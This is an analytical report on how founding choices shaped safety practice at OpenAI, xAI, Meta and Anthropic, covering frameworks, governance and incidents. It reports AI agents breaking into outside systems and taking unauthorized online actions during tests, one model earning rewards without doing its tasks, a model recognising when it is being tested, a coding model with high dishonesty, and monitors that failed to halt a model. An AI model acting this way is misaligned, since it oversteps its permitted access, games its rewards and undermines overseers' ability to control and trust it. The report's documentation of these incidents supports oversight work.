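According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and guards against them. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

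Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's central argument, that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". A company that improves its safeguards in response to problems has to experience those problems first. Robinson added that the failures grow larger as the systems become more capable. A method that was reasonable when the worst result was spam may therefore become unreasonable even if the company keeps working the same way.

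If each launch had a hypothetical 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure in 12 launches would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The purpose of the method is to learn from each launch, which should reduce the risk of the next. But Robinson argues that the harm from one failure may be growing faster than the chance of a failure is falling.

His main example came from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his account, reported in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI then strengthened its security, but the defences soon failed again. This time the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

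Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He said he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He also didn't want anyone to build much stronger models until researchers had found ways to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He thought the pressure to change would have to come from outside, because people inside were too busy rushing to consider it.

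Other industries have also learned from failures. The Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, only after the Thresher sank, so every safety method involves some trial and error. The disagreement is about how much a company should know before it takes the next step. Robinson's argument is strongest for irreversible failures and weakest for those a company can correct the same week, such as a chatbot's bad answers.

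A spokesperson answered that OpenAI makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. There is some evidence for this. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. The safety review changed a decision, and by that standard it was not merely for show.

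The published incidents are evidence on both sides. Fortune reported that by the middle of October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Australia's government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age. So many cases in a few months support Robinson's view that the safeguards lagged behind the systems. But a company looks worse when it publishes its failures than when it keeps quiet, and outsiders need such reports to learn about them. Bot Mutiny also notes reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the same time for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch, which covered Robinson's resignation, did not report any connection between it and the dismissals.

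### Safety plans before training

Iterative deployment does little to address what can go wrong before a release. An agent in training may already be able to use a computer and reach the internet, so a review just before launch comes too late to prevent a break-in during a test. In September 2026 Altman announced a change that addresses this problem. OpenAI must now write a complete safety plan before it starts any major reinforcement learning run that could greatly increase a model's abilities, according to *保安全还是保速度？* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Altman also promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

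The new rule moves safety work to the start of a project, as Microsoft did when it gave each product team a security adviser in the requirements phase. The rule could still become paperwork. Much depends on whether a safety lead can block a run because its plan is poor, and whether that decision holds while thousands of expensive chips sit idle. A count of the runs that OpenAI delayed or redesigned because of their plans would be useful evidence.

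OpenAI's formal authority to stop work has also become stronger since its founding. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit with 26% of the company. The *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum with the state's Attorney General that set conditions for the restructuring, requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board has final approval over safety decisions. Christiano, who had led alignment research in OpenAI's early years, joined the committee in September 2026.

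This comes close to the veto Altman proposed in 2015, except that it is now covered by a legal agreement with a state official. The restructuring left other early promises in doubt. In 2025, *Not For Private Gain* listed as unknown the future of the charter's commitment to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

### How much the founding explains

OpenAI's sense of urgency is the best candidate for imprinting. It appeared in the company's first months, came partly from Silicon Valley and the founders' fear of DeepMind, and Robinson described much the same thing a decade later. But it does not meet the hardest part of the definition, because the pressure has not gone away. OpenAI now competes with Google, Anthropic and others for customers and chips, and a lab that started today would probably hurry too. Altman and Brockman also still run the company, so an observer cannot tell whether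 the urgency is a lasting habit of the company or the opinion of two people.

OpenAI's need for computing power looks more like path dependence. Sutskever did not think in early 2016 that large clusters mattered most, so the founders did not build the company around them at first. Once bigger experiments gave better results, OpenAI needed more chips, then investors to pay for them, and then products to satisfy the investors. The products also needed chips, so the Superalignment team competed for hardware with the work that paid for it. Each step made the next more attractive, and the important steps came after the founding.

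OpenAI also made safety promises at its founding, and their history is evidence against a simple rule that founding values last. The promises attracted people such as Amodei, and those people had influence for some years. But OpenAI mostly left the promises as principles, while its plans for chips and hiring had targets that managers could check. When money became scarce and competition grew, leaders could compromise on a principle without breaking a procedure. OpenAI made the 20% promise in its eighth year, so its treatment of that promise was a later choice by identifiable managers.

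Robinson's remark about his colleagues' experience suggests another founding influence, which has received less attention than the emails. OpenAI's first employees came from software and machine learning, and they could most easily recognize and recruit people like themselves. Brockman's confidence that a team can master an unfamiliar field from first principles would have made outside specialists seem less necessary. This would be a founder effect, but it is only an inference from two men's descriptions of the company. If labs with different founders have just as few people from aviation or nuclear power, industry-wide habits would be a better explanation.

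The changes of 2025 and 2026 suggest that OpenAI's early choices are at most weakly locked in. The company accepted new duties for its directors, shelved a launch and moved safety planning ahead of training. It did so under pressure from state officials, embarrassing incidents and its own staff, and the latest changes are only a few months old. Altman also put off OpenAI's stock listing in September 2026, which removed one reason to hurry. If the safety plans start to delay training runs while the listing is on hold, and stop doing so when a listing approaches, financial pressure will explain the company's behavior better than anything the founders wrote in 2015.

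## xAI and Meta: how safety work was added and what became of it

Elon Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and in March 2023 founded a competitor, xAI, which he said would be a safer alternative. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now Meta, in 2004, long before a social network had any reason to plan for dangerous AI. Both companies later added safety staff and published safety frameworks, then lost or dispersed some of those staff. Both founders still run their companies, so an early habit that survives may reflect only the founder's current opinion.

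### What xAI promised at the start

When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be safe because it would find people interesting and want to keep them around. If that were true, a company would have less need for a team that can stop a model's release, and Musk offered no plan for safety staff. The company had twelve founding members and one outside safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

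Musk made much the same argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that people are more interesting than rocks. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI could find many other things more interesting than people, and that people it kept around because they were interesting might not have a good time.

xAI sold its chatbot, Grok, partly on its lack of restrictions. According to The Verge Today, the launch announcement in November 2023 promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. In February 2025 Musk asked users to share their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post", as the legal blog Notice & Comment recounts. ("NSFW" means sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work.) A safety team that tightened Grok's limits would therefore have been removing something the company advertised.

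### The published frameworks

xAI published its first safety framework after promising governments that it would. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI, Meta and 14 other companies agreed to set out how they would handle severe risks, in time for a summit in Paris the following February. xAI met the deadline with a draft.

In that draft, xAI (2025) said the rules would apply to future models "not currently in development". It launched Grok 3 a week later and has since disclosed that it began training Grok 4 in September 2024, so the draft apparently covered neither model. xAI promised an updated version within three months but took more than six. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted. In August, xAI published the finished framework and a model card, a short document on a model's tests and safeguards.

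xAI has revised the framework twice since then, and its limits and lines of responsibility have changed as follows:

| Version | Limits a model must meet before release | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Placeholders, such as "X%" with an example beside it | A planned "risk owner" each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and lies in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty | Unnamed risk owners |
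| December 2025 | The same | Unnamed risk owners, who also audit compliance and watch for incidents |
| June 2026 | No numbers, but xAI must judge the risks "acceptable" | Unnamed risk owners |

Some promises became weaker between the first two versions. The draft committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In the August version, xAI (2025) wrote that it "may" do so if it decided this was warranted.

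The honesty limit was lenient, and xAI exceeded it about a week after adopting it. The limit was a dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked a neutral question with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach. In the model card, xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant.

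That argument has some merit, since a coding tool has fewer chances to mislead people about medicine or politics. But dishonesty matters in code too, because a model can falsely report that its program works. xAI had also called the limit a criterion for deployment, without exempting coding models. However, both the draft and the December version allowed releases whose benefits outweighed a bad result on one benchmark. Under such a clause, a failed test stops a release only if someone has the authority to insist on stopping it.

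Outside rules shaped the later versions. xAI (2025) wrote the December framework to comply with a new California law and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100 deaths. In the June framework, xAI (2026) took its list of risks from the European Union's code of practice and added large-scale manipulation. It also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and made evaluations a condition of public release. These additions are real, but without numerical limits, outsiders can no longer catch a breach as they did with Grok Code Fast 1.

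### The safety staff and the lawsuit

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, led both the company's research and its safety work. Safety staff who wanted to delay a model therefore had to persuade the person responsible for building it. Similarly, one official at the Johnson Space Center had to assess his own work independently.

Norman Mu led a safety team at xAI. In a farewell post in February 2026, he listed the team's milestones as the first official risk management framework, the first model cards and several rounds of safety training. The published framework and first model cards date from the summer of 2025, more than two years after the company was founded. xAI may have had people working on safety before then, but it had few written procedures for them to apply.

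Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months, says he tried to introduce such procedures. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock listing. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, summarizes his complaint. Kim says Musk expected xAI to have suitable safety tests and processes, but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions and rejected Kim's proposals. He says Ba dismissed him abruptly in September 2025, just before Kim was due to speak to the company's leaders about safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters.

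These are one side's claims in a lawsuit over money, and no court has ruled on them. If they are true, xAI dismissed Kim about a month after it promised to protect employees who reported breaches of its framework. The promise might not have helped him, because it covered anonymous reports about the framework and he had complained openly about priorities. The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety announced that he would be its president.

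### The departures of February 2026

Ba left xAI on 10 February 2026, a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu. Mu and the head of product safety left at about the same time. By then half of the twelve founders had left. Ba thanked Musk publicly, and neither he nor Wu complained about safety.

Some former employees complained anonymously to The Verge about safety at xAI. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes one as saying, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." This person said Musk was trying to make the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a source calling safety "a dead org" at xAI. Both articles rely on The Verge's interviews, so neither independently confirms the other.

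Taken literally, "zero safety" is wrong, because xAI had trained its models to refuse some requests and had built filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. The remark is more plausible as a description of how little safety staff could achieve by early 2026. The departure of the people who wrote the framework supports that reading, though it does not prove why they left.

Musk said he had reorganized xAI "to improve speed of execution", which had meant parting with some people (Curry, 2026, *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*). He also told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones (Electrek, 2026). Musk's answer about the missing safety team, as thezvi summarizes it, was that such teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety".

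Musk's criticism of safety teams fairly describes decoupling, and Alcoa improved safety without relying on a separate department. But Alcoa's managers knew they could lose their jobs for failing to report harm to workers. If a company makes safety everyone's job without a similar penalty, employees may lose nothing by neglecting it. thezvi notes that Musk did not answer the claim that xAI engineers were putting changes straight into the public product.

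### The sexualized images

xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing tools to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. By January people were using them to make realistic sexual pictures of others without their consent, and researchers warned that some of the pictures seemed to show children. Governments on several continents demanded changes. After some delay, xAI said it had updated Grok to block such images.

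xAI's framework offered little protection against this. Its numerical limits concerned weapons and honesty, and no test in it measured how easily Grok would undress a real person in a photograph. In the version dated 30 December, xAI wrote that Grok's presence on X, Musk's social network, helped the company notice risks and respond quickly. The public did notice this one, but only after the pictures had begun to spread. OpenAI's iterative deployment has the same weakness when a harm is hard to undo.

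Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia's attorney general claims the companies removed standard safeguards to win users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Musk's AI business replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

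New Mexico sued on 1 December. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) describes the state's allegation that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok tended to produce such images. The state's announcement does not date those warnings. Warnings from before the release would suggest that managers overruled staff or never heard them, while warnings from January would show only that staff noticed the problem when everyone else did. All three states still have to prove their claims.

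### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early February 2026. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). By mid-March, only two of the other co-founders remained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026). A merger, a planned stock listing and an almost complete change of senior staff within five months are a good example of a second sensitive period.

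There are some signs that xAI changed its safety work during this period. The June framework made evaluations a condition of release, and *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported improvements in September. In July Musk proposed that rival labs review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That would be a stronger check than anything in xAI's framework. None of this shows who inside the company can now stop a launch.

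In October, Musk said that the AI unit, SpaceXAI, would be renamed SpaceXSI to follow a presidential order that calls AI "super intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

### Facebook's motto and its safety staff

Facebook added far more safety staff than xAI did, and it has had much longer to cut them. Its early motto was "move fast and break things". In a 2012 letter to investors, Zuckerberg wrote that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. He meant mainly that engineers should try new software without fear of errors. In 2014 Facebook replaced the motto with a promise to move fast with stable infrastructure, because fixing errors had begun to take more time than moving fast saved.

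Facebook, now Meta, had people removing harmful posts from its early years, but it expanded this work greatly after the 2016 American election, when Congress investigated how Russian agents had used the site. In May 2017 it had about 4,500 people reviewing posts. By the end of 2018 more than 30,000 people, including contractors, worked on safety and security. In 2021 the company put the number at 40,000 and its spending since 2016 at more than $13 billion. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2017 that the cost would significantly reduce profits.

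About half of the 30,000 people working on safety and security at Facebook reviewed posts that users had already published. Such work needs many people but gives them little influence over how engineers design a product. Facebook had a stronger check on launches for privacy because a regulator imposed it. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which included a $5 billion fine, required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before releasing it.

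The reductions began before the company's safety spending peaked. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which worked on political misinformation and incitement. Frances Haugen, a former member who leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021, said this showed that the company had relaxed too early. Facebook replied that it had moved the team's members to other groups to make their work more effective. In 2022 it disbanded a team that advised engineers on the possible harms of new products, and the company-wide layoffs of 2022 and 2023 also included safety staff.

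In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax several rules on speech, and use automatic filters mainly against illegal content and the most serious violations. He said it was time to "get back to our roots" and admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in return for wrongly removing fewer posts. Meta later reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, along with small increases in harassment and violent content. People who highly value free expression might consider this an improvement, but either way it shows that the founder could still reverse the earlier policy after eight years of investment.

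That May, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new products. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions. In October it cut jobs in the department that ran the reviews, though it still had a legal duty to review products.

### Meta's AI laboratory

Meta, then called Facebook, opened its AI laboratory, later known as FAIR, in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that modern AI relies on. The laboratory hired academics, published its results, and was separate from the product teams. This resembles the star blueprint in the Stanford study.

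LeCun deliberately deferred work on catastrophic risk. He argued that nobody can make a technology safe before knowing how it works, and compared calls to regulate superhuman AI to calls in 1925 to regulate transatlantic jets. This is Hanson's argument for waiting, applied inside a lab. LeCun did think future systems would need built-in guardrails, but expected engineers to design them along with the systems.

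Facebook did study nearer-term problems. In 2018 it set up a team, later called Responsible AI, that worked on issues such as whether its algorithms treated different groups of people fairly. In November 2023, as Meta hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, it moved most of that team to the group building its generative AI products. Meta said the staff would continue working on responsible AI. They now worked alongside the engineers but were no longer independent of them, the same tradeoff Ines faced at the fictional lab Alder.

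Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 to meet its Seoul promise. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models by how much they would help someone carry out a specified catastrophe. If a model would make possible an attack that could not be carried out without it, Meta would stop developing it. If a model would help substantially but the attack was already possible without it, Meta would keep it inside the company until safeguards reduced the risk.

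Senior managers made the final judgment, and Meta set no numerical limits because it thought tests of AI models were not yet reliable enough. That was scientifically defensible and arguably more honest than xAI's 50% limit, but the lack of numerical limits made a breach much harder for outsiders to detect. Mistakes would have been especially serious for Meta because it had released the weights of its Llama models and could not recall them. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and strip out its safeguards.

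### The superintelligence group

In June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work into a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, whose data company, Scale AI, had just sold Meta a 49% stake. Zuckerberg wrote in July that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. By early 2026, within its first year, the group that built the models had a director of alignment, Summer Yue, who had also come from Scale AI. FAIR had opened without a comparable post.

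Two weeks after Zuckerberg's letter, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules for chatbots had allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistakes and removed them. According to Reuters, the company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules had therefore passed through Meta's safety process, even though they allowed something most outsiders found indefensible. Meta restricted the topics its chatbots could discuss with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

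The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private. Meta tested it under a revised framework that also covered loss of control. Meta reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta investigated, found early signs of this on a small number of alignment tests, and decided not to delay the release because of it. By publishing the finding, Meta gave outsiders a chance to dispute its decision, which xAI had not done when it launched Grok 4.

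### Imprint or founder's opinion

Imprinting could explain much of this history. Facebook learned to value speed when it was small, and much of its later safety work shrank once the pressure eased. The hardest part of the definition to meet is that early traits must persist after a company's surroundings change. Facebook meets it better than most AI companies because its surroundings have changed enormously since 2004. xAI began with a promise of few restrictions and kept to it through a series of scandals, but the company is only three years old, so its surroundings have had little time to change.

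A simpler explanation is that each company did what its founder wanted at the time. Zuckerberg himself announced both the 2017 expansion and the 2025 retreat, and a lasting imprint does not explain the expansion. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been responding to Congress in 2017 and to a new president in 2025. Musk was defending the same theory of safe AI in 2026 as in 2023. The Stanford start-ups also changed their plans much less often while a founder was in charge, so Musk's leadership can explain xAI's stability on its own.

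The departure of ten of xAI's twelve co-founders is a small test of where its culture came from. The culture should have weakened if the first employees carried it, but survived if it came from Musk. The image scandal cannot settle this because it happened before most of the departures. Evidence about launches since March 2026 could, particularly if Musk's managers delayed some of them for safety reasons.

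Kim's lawsuit conflicts with the account of The Verge's sources. Kim says Musk wanted safety tests and a subordinate refused to carry them out, while the anonymous employees blamed Musk himself. Both could be right if Musk wanted tests for weapons but few limits on speech and sex. If a court accepts Kim's version, however, Musk's opinion cannot be the whole explanation, because the subordinate did not follow his instructions. Even then, the obstacle might have been one manager rather than a culture. If safety work improved soon after Ba left, that would suggest that the manager was the obstacle.

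The two explanations predict different outcomes if a founder changes his mind and stays. Suppose Musk gave a safety lead the authority to stop any Grok release and backed every decision for two years. If his opinion had been the only obstacle, engineers should adapt within a few months. If the company's founding had left an imprint, engineers would keep finding ways around the lead, perhaps by describing new models as minor updates.

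A planned handover to someone with full authority and the opposite view of safety would also distinguish between the two explanations. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he will probably decide when to hand over, and he may choose a successor who shares his view of safety.

Researchers can compare organizations that have the same founder but different origins without waiting for either event. Meta's superintelligence group began in 2025 with an alignment specialist, while FAIR began in 2013 without one. If Zuckerberg's opinion determines how Meta treats safety, the two groups should handle similar decisions in the same way. Musk's companies can be compared too, since SpaceX was founded in 2002 and xAI in 2023. In 2023, Reuters found at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency, though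 SpaceX has defended its record. Similar complaints at xAI suggest that Musk is the cause. But SpaceX also flies astronauts for NASA, which reviews its hardware before each mission. Grok's engineers now work for SpaceX, and if they adopt reviews of that kind, their habits will have changed without a change of founder.

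## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: what became of early safety commitments

If neglecting safety at a lab's founding can permanently shape its culture, taking safety seriously from the start should too. Anthropic and DeepMind are the best available test of this, because their founders worried about AI before they had a product. Both labs still employ many safety researchers, but both have also dropped promises that outsiders thought were central to the labs.

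### What Anthropic's founders kept and rejected

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021, after the disputes at OpenAI over safety and trust. They kept most of OpenAI's technical approach, as spin-offs often do even when they reject the parent's priorities. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei had helped discover "scaling laws", which describe how steadily a language model improves with more data and computing power. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. At Anthropic they kept training ever larger language models, so the company soon needed chips and investors as much as OpenAI did.

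Anthropic's founders rejected OpenAI's legal structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a for-profit company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The founders also made safety research a main purpose of the company. Even so, they deferred part of the safety work. Anthropic published its first rules for testing dangerous models in September 2023, more than two years after its founding and six months after it began selling Claude.

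Anthropic was cautious about racing at first. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Some outsiders believed that Anthropic's staff had promised never to advance the frontier of AI, though many employees denied this. By March 2024 the company was selling a model that beat GPT-4 on many published tests.

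The founders' reasoning always allowed for that. They expected other companies to build powerful AI whatever Anthropic did, and they thought safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models. On this view, a careful lab has to keep up with the leading developers, and falling far behind is itself a safety failure.

### When Anthropic would pause

Anthropic called its 2023 rules the Responsible Scaling Policy. They were conditional: if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, which it grouped into "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new terms. The conditions for pausing changed as follows:

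| Version | When Anthropic would pause | Exceptions and checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | If its models advanced faster than it could put the required safety procedures in place | It could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | If the safeguards for the next level were not ready | It could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
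| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | No logged change | No logged change |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No promise to pause | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic proceeds partly because rivals pose similar risks |
| 3.1 to 3.3 (April and May 2026) | No promise, but Anthropic states that it remains free to pause | The trust can request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |

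The first version was firm but allowed an exception. PC Gamer quotes its wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" under those conditions. The second version made the exception much wider, since a competitor no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a disaster. But Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think the company let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. Some employees had assured outsiders that the policy bound Anthropic.

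When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old promise no longer worked. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

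Anthropic therefore turned its strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals.

The timing looks suspicious. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and uncomfortably subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which included much of what the old policy would have required.

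Anthropic had loosened its rules to match its practice before. In 2024 it admitted finishing one set of evaluations three days late, and in response it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first put a security standard into effect, it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from that standard. But the policy also changed how people worked. To meet the standard's misuse requirements, Anthropic built filters that block questions about chemical and biological weapons.

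The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, because breaking a promise to pause would have embarrassed the company far more than publishing a worrying report does. They came to prefer the new version, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think a company that keeps an escape clause has a reason to argue that it is adding little risk, even when it is adding a lot.

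Their argument is reasonable, but if well-informed observers did not expect Anthropic to keep its best-known safety promise, the promise was already weak before it was deleted.

### Putting the founders' priorities into law

Anthropic's legal structure is harder to change than its policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who may not have a financial stake in the company and who elect four of its seven directors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, having explained in its October filing how the trust would share power with the founders.

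Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The share pays nothing, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The founders could give away 98% of their other shares and keep this vote. If most of them cannot agree, the share follows the public shareholders' vote. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

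Anthropic's arrangement is meant to keep the stock listing, a sensitive period, from reshaping the company. The listing even reduced investors' formal influence. The forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, explains that investors with preferred shares used to elect one director. The founders' share now determines who fills that seat.

The trust has less power than four board seats would normally give it. One of its seats was empty in October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. According to loops, the chief executive broke any tie under the rules in force before the listing. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes another limit, based on TechCrunch's reporting. When the trust fills one designated seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse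 and let employees vote on it. The founders choose three directors, so they would have a majority if employees supported them on the fourth. That is probably why *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Outsiders would struggle to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that shareholders can sue over it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, such a stake would cost on the order of $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce it separately.

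That still leaves the question of who can stop a launch. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. A board committee helps oversee safety. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. The trust could replace directors who ignored a danger, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, but a model might be on the market long before then.

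The trust's current members include a former head of the Federal Reserve, a physicist, a national security specialist and the head of a health charity. Mowshowitz thinks they look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. The founders helped choose the first trustees. The law therefore preserves the power of certain people more securely than any particular safety rule. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that directors will begin serving staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board. Until then, nobody can tell whether Anthropic would keep its priorities without its seven founders.

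### What Anthropic did when things went wrong

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about daily habits than legal documents are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes several times when the company accepted delays. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had begun earning rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April it froze changes to its production training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month, and during that time it found problems in more than 10% of them.

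Shortly after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and suspended most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work. Microsoft similarly halted Windows development in 2002, but Anthropic acted before any public disaster.

The effort missed something important. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, and the models had been told they had no internet access. Days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in one of the institute's own tests.

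Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence and had usually checked only a sample of records after the tests. Some of its staff had dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Anthropic paused the riskier tests and some training, added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and planned an independent review with the evaluation group METR.

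In a September analysis, Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, in some cases tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide what they had done. But in one of Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 still attacked after researchers edited a record of the incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation.

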